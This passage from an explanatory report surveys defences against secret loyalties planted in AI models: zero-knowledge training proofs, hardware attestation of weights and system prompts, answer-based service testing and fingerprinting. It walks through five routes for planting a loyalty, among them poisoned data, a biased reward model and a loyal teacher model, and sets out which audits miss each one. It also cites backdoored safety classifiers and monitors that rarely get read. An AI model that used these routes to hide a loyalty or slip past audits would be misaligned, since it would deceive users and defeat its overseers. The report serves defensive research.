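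Liao and colleagues have built a prototype that could help with the scoring. It takes 50 to 206 seconds to prove a score from a reward model with 1 to 8 billion weights. If one GPU is enough, proving a million scores at the slowest rate would cost about $170,000. But they don't claim to prove that the reward model is unbiased. If the reward model gave slightly higher scores to answers that favoured the conglomerate, every proof would still pass while training made the assistant loyal to it.

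### Committing first and answering questions later

A proof of training history, like an exact re-run, will pass even if the committed data includes the 5,000 planted procurement conversations. A zero-knowledge proof makes this problem worse in one respect, because it hides them from outsiders along with the trade secrets.

ZkAudit, a system from 2024, lets auditors question data that they can't see. The company first commits to its dataset $D$ and weights $\theta$, and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Later, an auditor asks a question in the form of a function $F$. The company computes

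$$a = F(D, \theta)$$

in private, then gives the auditor the answer $a$ and a proof that it is correct. For an image classifier with 3.5 million weights, Liang and colleagues list ZkAudit's proving time as 328 seconds per update.

Because the company makes its commitment first, it can't clean up its data after hearing the question. An auditor can therefore safely reveal a new data filter once the company has committed.

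Many useful questions about loyalty are easy to write as functions:

- How many training examples mention the conglomerate?
- Does the dataset contain this document from a whistleblower?
- How often does each company win in the examples that compare bids?
- How many examples did a model with this hash write?

The third question would expose the conglomerate's extra wins only if the function can recognise a comparison and identify the winner. The fourth depends on honest records of where the examples came from, because the proof can't show that a label was true when the company committed to it.

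An auditor could also ask the company to run a monitoring model on every training example and prove how many it flagged. Xia and colleagues put the time needed to prove a 13-billion-weight model's work at about 0.39 seconds per token. At that rate, a million conversations of 1,000 tokens each would take about 108,000 GPU-hours and cost $325,000. Ten trillion tokens of pre-training data would cost about $3.3 billion. Full monitoring is therefore plausible for post-training, but pre-training data would have to be sampled. Even with a proof that the monitor was run, it could still miss subtle favouritism.

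Some functions are easy to write but impossible to compute in practice. Once the auditor defines "favour", whether the model favours the conglomerate on any input of 100 tokens has a definite answer, but the company would have to try about $10^{500}$ inputs to find it. Whether somebody intended the favouritism isn't a function of the data and weights, because an employee could have written the same examples by mistake or on purpose.

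Other questions need human judgement, such as whether a briefing unfairly omitted a lawsuit. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies calculations that consult an outside source, such as a person or a physical experiment. It shows that, in a standard cryptographic model, no zero-knowledge method works for all such calculations, even with far more computing time. But one does work if the source cryptographically signs each answer. For example, a panel of reviewers could read a random sample of conversations and sign a verdict on each. The company could then prove how many verdicts were unfavourable without publishing the conversations, but it would have to show the sample to the reviewers.

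## Showing that the model in service is the model that was checked

Even if a verifier checks every update of a training run and finds nothing wrong, users may be talking to a different model. The company might load different weights onto its servers by mistake, to save money, or to give somebody a loyal assistant. People can use a hash to check a file they download, but when they reach a model over a network, somebody has to show which file the server is running.

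### Signing the weights

The developer of an open model can publish a hash of the weights and sign it with a private key that nobody else has. Anyone who downloads the model can detect a swapped file by comparing its hash with the published one. They can also check the signature with the developer's public key, and a hacker who replaces the published hash can't produce a valid signature for the new one. An auditor can sign the same hash to identify the weights it examined. A signature doesn't show how the weights were trained, so tying them to a declared training run still takes re-runs or proofs.

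Someone who uses a model through a website or an API receives only text, so they can't hash the model's weights. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists changes a company could make while keeping the same model name, such as switching to a smaller model when demand is high, skipping layers, shortening the context, using a cheaper system prompt, or reusing an old answer to a similar question. Each change saves money, and users can't detect it from the visible text if the company makes it rarely enough.

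Some services differ from what they advertise. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the developer's own weights. Cost-cutting or misconfiguration could explain those results, but a company that can switch to a cheaper model without disclosing it could also switch to a model with hidden loyalties.

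### How remote attestation works

Attestation depends on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware seals off so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what runs inside. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a current version. Intel's processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys the host computer never has, and NVIDIA's GPU extends the same protection to the model's weights and calculations.

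A remote user can check such a machine in five steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a private key and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads. The result is called a measurement.
3. That software contains the hash of the approved weights. It hashes the weights it receives and refuses to load them if the values differ.
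4. The user's device sends a random number. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and a key for an encrypted connection.
5. The device checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and looks for the measurement in a public log of approved versions. If both checks pass, it sends the question over the encrypted connection.

The service in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) handles weights as in step 3. Its designers fixed the expected hashes inside the measured software, so nobody can change the weights without changing the measurement too. If $H$ is the hash function, $C$ the serving code, $\theta$ the weights and $s$ the system prompt, the measurement is in effect

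$$m = H\big(C,\,H(\theta),\,H(s)\big)$$

The random number stops the company from replaying an old report. The connection key stops it from attesting one machine and answering from another.

Language models need this protection on both the processor and the GPU because, as Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) points out, the processor launches the GPU's work and handles the user's text and the weights. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, the measured software on the processor, rather than the user, checks the GPU's signed report and starts the model only if the report passes.

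Users need the log because they can't check a measurement without knowing which value to expect. If the company told each customer the value privately, it could give a ministry the measurement of a loyal model and give everyone else the measurement of a clean one. A transparency log is a public list where the company can add entries but not remove them. The log's keeper arranges the entries in a tree of hashes, so a phone can confirm that a measurement is among a million entries by checking about 20 hashes. The company could still add the loyal model's measurement, but auditors would see an entry for a model they hadn't examined.

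*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a way to link a model's answers to its audit. The trusted environment runs the audit's code and test questions on the model, then publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of the model and the audit to the result. When the model later answers a user, a new statement links the prompt and the answer to that model and result. The user can therefore confirm, without receiving the weights, that the audited model wrote the answer. Scher and Thiergart suggest the same approach for governments that want to test each other's models.

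### Attesting the system prompt

The same measurement can include the system prompt, so outsiders could confirm that the live prompt matches the published one, as Chan suggests. He thinks developers could start by stating in their safety frameworks that they intend to offer this check, because a company may be more willing to accept the burden if it knows others are doing the same.

Two cases give some reason to want this check. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) compares an officially published system prompt, which resembles a statement of values, with a much longer leaked version. Leaked copies can be wrong, so the comparison doesn't prove that the company withheld anything. A signed hash would show which text was in use. In the second case, xAI's published history of Grok's prompts lacked the line that the company blamed for antisemitic posts. Attestation would have revealed the mismatch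 while that line was in use.

A hash of one block of text may not cover instructions added from elsewhere. Many products build their prompts from several pieces, such as the date, the user's saved preferences and descriptions of tools. If the code can also fetch a paragraph from a database that the company can edit, somebody could put "recommend our owner's hotels" there without changing the attested text. Auditors would need to read the code that assembles the prompt and confirm that it accepts no unlogged instructions.

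A company can also steer a model without changing the prompt or the weights. It could adjust the activations while the model runs, or raise the probability of certain words just before the program picks the next token. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) therefore proposes attesting these settings along with the weights and serving code, and recording every change in a signed log. Independent auditors would judge whether the settings fit the company's declared policy, since a hash can only show whether the settings have changed.

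### Which hardware supports it, and what it costs

NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support this kind of protected computing, and researchers have since tested protected computing on the newer H200 and B200. Google Cloud rents Confidential G4 machines with signed attestation for both the CPU and the GPU. Microsoft Azure also runs language models in protected virtual machines.

Measurements of the cost vary a great deal:

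| Work | Hardware | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | 4% to 8% lower throughput |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) | One H100 | 21% to 30% longer waits for answers |
| Asad and Grunseid | Up to eight B200s | About 1% to 3% lower throughput when well configured, 30% to 40% in poorly suited setups |

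Most of the slowdown comes from moving data and commands between chips, because the hardware has to encrypt them. The calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid found that sending the GPU one command took 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in protected mode. They also built a small test program that sends about 181 commands for each step of text generation, and each step took 2.4 times as long in protected mode. When they bundled all the commands into one, each step took 1.04 times as long.

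This is also part of why the studies' results differ. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that on an H200 the overhead is high for short inputs and small batches, then falls as the GPU has more calculation to do per transfer. A busy commercial service's overhead would usually be nearer the low end. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, but they publish their configurations and ran each comparison on the same machine. If they are right, performance is a weak reason not to attest a system prompt.

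### What developers offer users

No major developer seems to give ordinary users of its main chatbot a signed statement of which weights and system prompt produced an answer. The nearest thing may be Azure's confidential inference service. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), its publicly verifiable policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt.

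Other services use attestation mainly to protect privacy. Cohere's *Security Model* describes an encrypted service meant to prevent everyone involved in running it, including Cohere, from seeing a customer's prompts and responses. Google's *Private AI Compute* uses attestation and encryption to connect people's devices to Gemini models in a protected environment. Google says an outside auditor has validated the design, and leaves deeper independent verification to future releases. The auditor, NCC Group (2025), spent 100 person-days on its review but excluded the AMD-based confidential computing platform.

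Apple asks its users to take less on trust. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple is extending its private AI service to Google's data centres. Apple says its transparency guarantees cover everything from firmware to application code, and it keeps an append-only public ledger of the Google hardware in the service. These measures are meant to stop anyone from extracting users' data, and a service could implement them fully while running a biased model.

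Developers have their own reason to adopt confidential computing, since it can protect their weights from theft. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes how a developer can encrypt its weights and release the key only to a machine that has passed attestation. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the company's research as a way to secure both model weights and user data. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027 at about 70%. If they do, adding a public hash of the weights should be technically easy, but whether they add one depends on whether customers or regulators ask for it.

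Privacy could also make a loyalty harder to catch. If a company can't read any conversations, it can't search them for answers that favour one conglomerate, and users would have to report suspicious answers themselves. Attesting the weights doesn't require hiding conversations from the company, so a regulator could ask for attestation without asking for that privacy.

### Testing a service by its answers

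Someone who has the reference weights can check a service without special hardware by comparing its answers with those the weights should produce. Even a service running those weights won't match exactly, because token sampling is partly random and different chips round numbers differently.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, remove most of the randomness by having the service and the verifier use the same random seed. For each possible next token $i$, the program adds a random number $g_i$ from the seed, multiplied by a setting $T$ called the temperature, to the model's score $\ell_i$. It then picks the token with the highest total. The verifier repeats the calculation and measures how far the service's token $t$ fell short of the winner:

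$$\delta = \max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_t + T g_t)$$

Suppose the verifier's totals are 7.31 for "the" and 7.30 for "a". If the service picked "a", the gap is 0.01, which a rounding difference could easily explain. If it picked a word with a total of 4.10, the gap is 3.21, which rounding is unlikely to explain. On an honest service, more than 98% of tokens match exactly. The verifier caps extreme gaps and averages over many tokens because a single odd token is weak evidence.

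To decide how large an average should count as suspicious, Karvonen and colleagues generated answers honestly on two types of GPU, using one chip or four, and treated the spread of those results as harmless noise. They then tried to detect services that had changed something, while wrongly flagging at most 1% of honest batches. This table gives their results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

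| Tokens checked | Weights rounded to 4 bits | Stored intermediate results rounded to 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Detecting the coarser weights takes only a thousand tokens, about two pages of text. The small temperature change stayed within the noise from mixing different GPUs, but a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the service.

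In November 2025 the team also tested five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 questions for each and always taking the most probable token, so no shared seed was needed. Groq's results were close to those of the reference weights. SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the gap. The test can therefore detect a changed prompt but can't by itself distinguish it from changed weights.

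This kind of test may catch a loyal copy more easily than questions about loyalty would. Fine-tuning usually shifts a model's scores a little on unrelated topics, so a swap might show up in answers about cooking even if nobody meets the activation condition. Karvonen and colleagues tested rounding and sampling errors rather than planted loyalties, so this use still needs testing. An attacker could also train the copy to stay as close as possible to the original on ordinary questions.

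A more serious problem is that the company can decide who gets which model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, describe such a service as a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{service}} = \big(1-q(x)\big)\,\pi_{\text{reference}} + q(x)\,\pi_{\text{other}}$$

Here $q(x)$ is the chance that a request $x$ goes to the other model, and may depend on the request or on what came before it. Zhu and colleagues make their test hard to recognise by using ordinary questions and asking each one only once. They collect many answers to the same question from the reference model and check where the service's answer ranks among them. If the models are the same, the ranks spread evenly. But if the company sends only the ministry's requests to the loyal copy, $q$ is zero for everyone else. Tests from outside accounts will then never reveal the copy, so the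 ministry would have to run the test itself.

### Checking a closed model

All these comparisons need the reference weights, which the public doesn't have for closed models such as GPT or Claude. A developer could still use the comparisons to check whether a rogue engineer had swapped the weights file on its servers, and an inspector with confidential access to the weights could do the same.

Bruckner's method can check a model's identity without access to its weights. He asked 165 models, in four languages, to do things like name a random number between 1 and 100, and compared how often they gave each answer. Each model gave certain answers much more often than others, and these answers differed between models. With the full set of questions, at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the test wrongly rejects 7.3% of genuine matches and accepts 7.3% of non-matches. The study cost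 about $34. In 10 of 34 cases where two companies offered nominally the same model, the answers differed by more than the test allows for one model.

For a closed model, the verifier has to take the fingerprint from the developer's own service. That can expose a dishonest reseller, but it can't show that the developer is serving the weights an auditor examined. Fingerprinting also has a 7.3% error rate when telling whole models apart, so it is unlikely to detect a lightly altered copy.

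A third route uses cryptography. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the company publishes a hash of its closed model, records the scores behind each token, and sends the user a cryptographic commitment to those scores with each answer. A verifier later picks answers at random, and the company must prove how far their recorded scores depart from those of the hashed model. The records take about 1 kilobyte per token. Proving every answer would be far too slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing proofs take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights.

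Anchuri and colleagues propose an alternative that requires less computation, in which the company commits to all the intermediate results and reveals a few along random paths from the output back to the input. Their security argument assumes that different models produce clearly different intermediate results. This is reasonable when a small model is substituted for a large one, but less so when the substitute is a copy of the original, changed only slightly to train in a loyalty.

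### When two models count as the same

Companies often serve a quantised copy of a model, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. This copy has a different hash from the model that the auditor checked, even if nobody has tampered with it. Accepting any copy that behaves similarly could let an attacker hide a change. *Attestable Audits* avoids this by quantising the model inside the trusted environment, which signs a statement linking the old hash to the new one. The audit should cover the quantised copy too, because rounding the weights can change how a model behaves.

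Verifiers also have to decide how much noise to accept. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, one widely used program for running models differed from another about as much as a deliberately degraded service did. They did not count this difference as honest noise, and they note that users must choose which differences matter to them. Attestation avoids the problem because it compares exact hashes of both the software and the weights.

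Product names and models don't always match one to one. Bruckner found the same weights listed as a dated version, as "latest", as a free tier and with different levels of reasoning. The name "latest" can also be reassigned to new weights. Other products cover several models under one name by using a router, a program that sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. A signed report for such a product should identify the weights behind each answer, and auditors should examine the router, since it could send one customer's requests to a model that nobody else uses.

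If a company changes its weights every two weeks and a thorough audit takes two months, the attested model will always be one that nobody has finished checking. The company could keep an audited version available for longer, and a ministry might accept a slightly older assistant in order to use one that has been checked. Prompt changes are easier to check because an auditor can read the new lines in a few minutes.

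### Who has to be trusted

Attestation replaces trust in the company's word with trust in several other parties, starting with the chip maker, whose keys make the signatures valid. A thief who stole those keys, or a government that forced the chip maker to use them, could get valid signatures on reports for a machine running anything. Apple reduces this risk for the components that could leak users' data by requiring attestation rooted in at least two independent vendors.

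Somebody also decides which measurements count as correct. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns this to a "key-release authority", which keeps the reference values and the rules for checking them. If the developer fills that role, the party under suspicion decides which measurements pass. To guard against a loyalty ordered by a chief executive, the reference hash has to come from an outside auditor who examined those exact weights. The user's device must do the comparison with software that the developer doesn't control, since the developer's own app could report a match whatever the result.

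Physical security is the weakest assumption when a company owns its data centres, because its staff can spend months alone with the machines. Researchers have repeatedly broken trusted hardware. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and note that inspectors with physical access can often make up for weak technology. Renting machines from an independent cloud company would also help, because the developer would need that company's cooperation to tamper with them.

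### A valid certificate for a disloyal model

Suppose all of this works, but the chief executive had the loyalty trained into the weights before anybody hashed them. The company signs the hash, adds it to the log and loads those weights. The chips' signed reports are all true, but every user still receives an assistant that favours the conglomerate. Attestation identifies the weights but doesn't check what training put into them. For this reason, Banerjee and Aarne count both untampered training data and untampered weights as part of a model's integrity.

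Attestation does make a loyalty easier to investigate. If everyone uses the same weights, a fault that one tester finds affects every user, and the log shows when the company began serving the model. Investigators can keep the weights and test them again as their methods improve. The company also can't quietly give the ministry a special copy.

But an attacker can put the targeting inside the weights instead. The translation model that softens one contract's penalty clause has the same hash for every customer. An auditor and the shipping firm's victim would receive identical signed reports, but only the victim would give the model a document containing KV-7731.

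## What a complete chain of checks would catch, and who could run it

Suppose an invented developer, Larkfield, adopts every check described so far. It publishes its specification and system prompt, and it commits to its data, code, settings and seeds before training. Its software records every update, and an outside auditor, who can read the training data, re-runs a random 1% of the pre-training updates and 10% of the post-training ones. Larkfield labels each synthetic example with a hash of the model that wrote it, and its servers attest which weights they have loaded. Assume that nobody has stolen a key, broken the hardware or forged a log. Somebody who wants Larkfield's assistant to favour the conglomerate could still try several methods, and some would work.

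### Five routes into one assistant

An engineer could train a loyalty into a copy of the assistant and load that copy onto the servers after the audit. Even if the copy closely imitated the original, its hash would differ from the audited weights' hash, so a customer's device would reject the server's signed report.

The engineer could instead train the real assistant on the 5,000 procurement conversations during post-training and leave them out of the record. At 16 conversations per update, that takes 313 undeclared updates. The chance that the auditor's 10% sample misses all of them is less than one in 100 trillion. If the engineer fit the conversations into 20 updates, the chance would be 12%, and only a re-run or proof of every post-training update would eliminate it. Attestation can't help, since the servers are running exactly the weights that Larkfield released.

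If the engineer adds the conversations to the dataset before Larkfield commits to it, every re-run will reproduce the loyalty and every proof will pass. The auditor then has to find the conversations by reading the data. Reading may not expose some kinds of poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne describe inductive backdoors, in which a model learns both a trigger and a harmful behaviour by generalising from examples that need not contain either. They know of no technique that detects such data.

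A loyalty can also come from the reward model that scores the assistant's answers. Suppose it adds 0.05 to the score of any answer that picks the conglomerate's bid. Developers often penalise the assistant for moving away from its earlier behaviour $p_0$, with a strength $\beta$. The behaviour that earns the most after this penalty is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

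where $r$ is the score and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the bonus multiplies the odds of picking the conglomerate by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. Among three equally good bids, the assistant would pick the conglomerate's 45% of the time instead of 33%.

Re-runs and proofs would pass, because every update follows the declared rule. The auditor could still find the bonus by swapping the companies' names in recorded answers and scoring them again. If the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, about 800 pairs would be enough to detect the bonus with reasonable confidence. The swaps would have to include the conglomerate's name, but software could try every company in the data.

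In the last route, a teacher model that already favours the conglomerate writes some of the assistant's training examples. The assistant might pick up the preference through subliminal learning even if the examples look harmless, but their labels would let the auditor trace them to the teacher.

| How the loyalty enters | Reading the declared data | Re-running or proving updates | Attesting the weights in service | Examining the reward model and teachers |
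|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights swapped after the audit | Misses it, because the data is clean | Misses it, because the audited run was honest | Catches it, because the hash differs | Misses it |
| Undeclared updates | Misses it, because the examples aren't there | Catches it if an altered update is checked | Misses it, because these are the released weights | Misses it |
| Poisoned data in the declared set | May catch it if the examples look unusual | Misses it, because the re-run uses the same data | Misses it | Misses it, unless a teacher wrote the examples |
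| Biased reward model | May show a drift in the recorded answers | Misses it, because the biased scores are declared | Misses it | May catch it by swapping names and rescoring |
| Loyal teacher model | Usually misses it, because the text looks harmless | Misses it, because the examples are declared | Misses it | May catch it if tests or records expose the teacher |

Reading the specification and system prompt would expose none of these.

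### Departures from the declared run

Let $R$ be everything in Larkfield's training record, including the data and the reward model, and let $T(R)$ be the weights that training on that record produces. Re-runs, proofs and attestation together test whether the weights in service satisfy

$$\theta = T(R)$$

Provenance checks catch departures from the declared run, such as swapped weights or undeclared updates, because these break this equation. They don't catch a loyalty that comes from poisoned declared data, a biased reward model or a loyal teacher, because these are all part of $R$ and the equation still holds.

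The equation is still worth checking, because otherwise Larkfield could show the auditor a clean dataset that it never used. Once the auditor knows that $R$ produced the assistant, whatever trained a loyalty into the assistant must be somewhere in $R$. A post-training set of a million conversations is far easier to search than the $10^{500}$ possible inputs of 100 tokens. But $R$ also contains other models, such as the reward model and the teacher, which are as hard to read as the assistant.

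### Graders, filters and teachers have histories too

Larkfield's reward model, its teacher models, and the filters that choose the assistant's training documents all have weights from earlier training runs. Any of them could be loyal to the conglomerate, and the auditor can't tell by confirming that Larkfield used the declared versions.

A filter can create a bias just by removing documents. Suppose Larkfield collects 10,000 articles about the conglomerate, of which 3,000 are critical, and the filter removes 2,000 of the critical ones. The share of critical articles falls from 30% to 12.5%, yet every remaining article is genuine. The auditor would need to see what the filter removed as well as what it kept. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an attacker could replace a good filter with a worse one or poison the data that trains it, and they recommend requiring several people to approve any change.

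Programs that look for problems can also be compromised. In 2026, Bowers and colleagues reported that 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety classifier, a model that screens other models' conversations. The classifier's general performance dropped too little for testers to notice. If the auditor uses an AI model to read Larkfield's data, someone has to check that model too.

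If each model depended on a reward model, a filter and a teacher, and each of those depended on three more, an auditor tracing five generations back would have up to 363 models to examine. The real number would be smaller, because developers reuse models. The chain eventually ends at models trained only on text and ratings from people. But few of those older training runs are likely to have records that anyone can check, so even a careful developer starting today would inherit some helper models with unknown histories.

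The regress is getting more serious as AI systems take over the work of training. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, reports that AI agents already write most of the research code at leading companies. They also generate and filter training data, supply reward signals, create tests for new models and summarise the results. The report is mainly about the risk of an agent with harmful goals that nobody intended, but an agent with a secret loyalty would have the same opportunities to influence its successors.

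Testing a helper model directly may not show whether it is safe. Pistillo and colleagues say that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish models in ordinary use from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. An auditor who suspected Larkfield's teacher might therefore have to retrace its training rather than rely on its answers.

Larkfield can limit how far back it has to check. It could use teacher models built on a different base model, which would mostly prevent subliminal learning. It could also score the same answers with reward models from two developers and investigate where they disagree, because one attacker is less likely to have compromised both. The comparison wouldn't help if both models had learned from the same poisoned web pages.

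### An engineer and a chief executive

If the attacker is an engineer, Larkfield wants to find the loyalty too, so the engineer has to hide it from colleagues as well as outsiders. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve each change to the data and each release, and that the company log who approved it, what testing was done and how the model should behave. Under those rules, the engineer has to persuade a colleague that 5,000 procurement conversations belong in the dataset, and the log records who approved adding them.

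A chief executive can authorise the declared run. He could ask for training data that makes the assistant more decisive about procurement, choose the loyal model as its teacher, and approve the reward model that gives the conglomerate its bonus. Each decision might look like ordinary business. If staff followed his instructions and recorded them accurately, Larkfield would pass every re-run and produce valid proofs.

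He could also use a rule that doesn't name anybody. For example, he might tell the reward model to prefer suppliers that have completed at least 20 bridges, knowing that only the conglomerate has. An auditor could read the rule and see nothing wrong with it. Someone familiar with the construction industry would have a better chance of spotting who gains.

Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as evidence of what executives may do when nobody holds them to account. Large corporate frauds usually involve many employees, any of whom might talk, but in Forethought's coup scenario, obedient AI systems have replaced those employees. Executives can't yet do without staff, because senior people still set overall research directions and make the most important decisions about training and release, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

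An executive who uses AI agents to plant a loyalty still has to tell them what to do, probably in plain language. Investigators could look for that instruction without understanding every technical step the agents took. But people read little of what agents do. According to Pistillo and colleagues' account of Anthropic's figures, the company's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and staff read about 50. If staff chose flagged transcripts at random, each would have a one in 2,000 chance of being read. Other AI systems sort and summarise the flags first, so a blatant request to plant a loyalty should have a better chance than that, provided nobody has compromised those systems.

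Forethought recommends training AI systems that do research to refuse requests to insert secret loyalties or get around security. Those systems would then refuse to help the executive, but he may be able to change the weights that the refusals depend on. He might also have access to a version that Larkfield never trained to refuse. Forethought therefore wants companies to restrict access to such versions, with security strong enough to stop their own senior executives. Someone outside the executive's control would have to hold the keys and receive the logs.

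### How long a loyalty can stay secret in a declared recipe

Committing to a training recipe doesn't reveal it, so the executive risks exposure only once an auditor, a regulator or a new employee can open the file. Even then, a reader who doesn't count the winning bids could miss the loyalty.

The attacker does lose the ability to destroy the evidence quietly. If Larkfield has to keep the committed data for ten years, investigators can return to it with better tools or a tip from a former employee. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that somebody uncovers the loyalty. The chance that somebody does so within ten years is

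$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

Nobody knows the annual chance of discovery. It could be close to zero for training data that looks innocent, and discovery after a coup would come too late. But an executive who wanted the model to favour a friend's company might decide that a permanent record that included his approval made the scheme too risky.

Forethought argues that companies could introduce safeguards before anyone in charge has a reason to resist them, because leaders may start to consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity. A future executive could try to remove the safeguards, but staff and regulators might ask why.

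### Whether defenders have the advantage

Researchers agree that current defences are weak, but differ in how hopeful they are about better ones. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* is optimistic because every secret loyalty serves somebody in particular, which Kwon and colleagues call "a distinct but tractable defensive foothold". They think secret loyalties need technical solutions because secrecy protects these loyalties from public criticism.

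The number of people worth testing for may be manageable. A list of the most worrying foreign leaders, senior officials and AI executives might have about 25 names. Adding every insider with access to training might bring it to between 500 and 2,000. With 50 possible activation conditions and 20 audits for each pairing of person and condition, 25 names would take 25,000 audits and 2,000 names would take two million. A tester would still miss a condition as specific as KV-7731, and the list might omit the owner of a shipping firm.

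A company can also install loyalties in test models, as Lamerton and Roger did, and study what traces they leave. An attacker may need a way to confirm that a loyalty works, and investigators might be able to use the same method. The method is more useful to investigators if it is general than if it depends on a password that only the attacker knows.

A loyalty in one company's model is unlikely to appear in a competitor's. A ministry could therefore ask models from three companies to rank the same bids and investigate any model that regularly disagreed with the others. The comparison would be less useful if one model were far more capable than the rest, because the others might not be able to judge its work. It could also miss a loyalty that a state had planted in several companies' models by poisoning public data.

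Catching an attacker also does more lasting good than finding an accidental fault. Larkfield could dismiss a rogue engineer, remove the planted data and retrain the assistant, whereas a harmful tendency that nobody intended might come back in the next training run for the same unknown reason. But a hostile state can recruit another engineer, and the people who discover a loyalty to the chief executive may not have the power to dismiss him.

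Banerjee and Aarne are more concerned that much of the defence doesn't exist yet. They describe training system security, data audits, model audits and monitoring of models in use as "significantly underdeveloped", and doubt that companies will invest enough without government help. They recommend that US intelligence agencies test developers' defences by trying to break into their systems, and that private security firms do so by trying to poison their models.

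They think recording a model's full history needs further research because it would take so much storage. A complete log might include the weights before and after every update, the gradients, the optimiser state and the data. At 10 terabytes per checkpoint, saving one after each of 100,000 updates would take a million terabytes. They also want more research on repeatable training, because the weights change constantly during training and an auditor has no fixed hash to compare them with.

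Some of that research now exists. Liu and Sharma's system stores short fingerprints instead of full checkpoints, and Donaghy and colleagues made a complete pre-training run repeatable, although both worked with models far smaller than commercial ones. Research on disguised training data has moved more slowly. Lamerton and Roger call dataset monitoring "a primary line of defence", but it might still miss data that looks as innocent as the procurement conversations. A complete provenance system could therefore be ready before anyone can reliably detect disguised data in the datasets it certifies.

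### What auditors can demand under new state laws

Somebody also needs permission to examine the record. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US law to require large AI developers to hire independent auditors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement takes effect in January 2028 for developers above the computing and revenue thresholds that California uses for large developers.

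The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the audit every year. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The auditor must receive "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of the documents that the Act requires developers to publish. The developer can insist that the auditor review them on its premises without taking notes or making copies.

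The Act doesn't mention training data or training records in its rules on access. An auditor could demand them only if they were reasonably necessary for the audit, which covers whether the developer complies with the Act's section on catastrophic risk. That section requires the developer to publish a framework that, like California's, covers how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes. An auditor could reasonably ask for access logs and checkpoint hashes to check that protection, but would find it harder to justify counting how often each company wins in 5,000 comparisons of bids.

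Developers could widen the audit themselves. If Larkfield promised in its framework to let outsiders re-run 10% of its post-training updates, the auditor would have to check whether it kept the promise. A company that promised less would face a narrower audit, so the law gives auditors less access to developers that are trying to avoid scrutiny.

The auditor also has to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including which senior staff are responsible for compliance and what power they have. If the chief executive can override every approval at Larkfield, that should appear in the report. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

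Two other parts of the Act might help investigators. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state, and privately held ones must list everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. That would give the state some names to use when testing a model for hidden loyalties. The Act also protects whistleblowers, but Latham & Watkins explain that the protection covers employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who found a strange file while preparing training data might not qualify.

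California passed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026, but neither appears to give auditors a right to see training records. One, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations" that assess the risks of AI systems. It explicitly doesn't require any developer to hire one, and an approved organisation would see only what a developer agreed to show it. CIO Dive reports that the other law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity.

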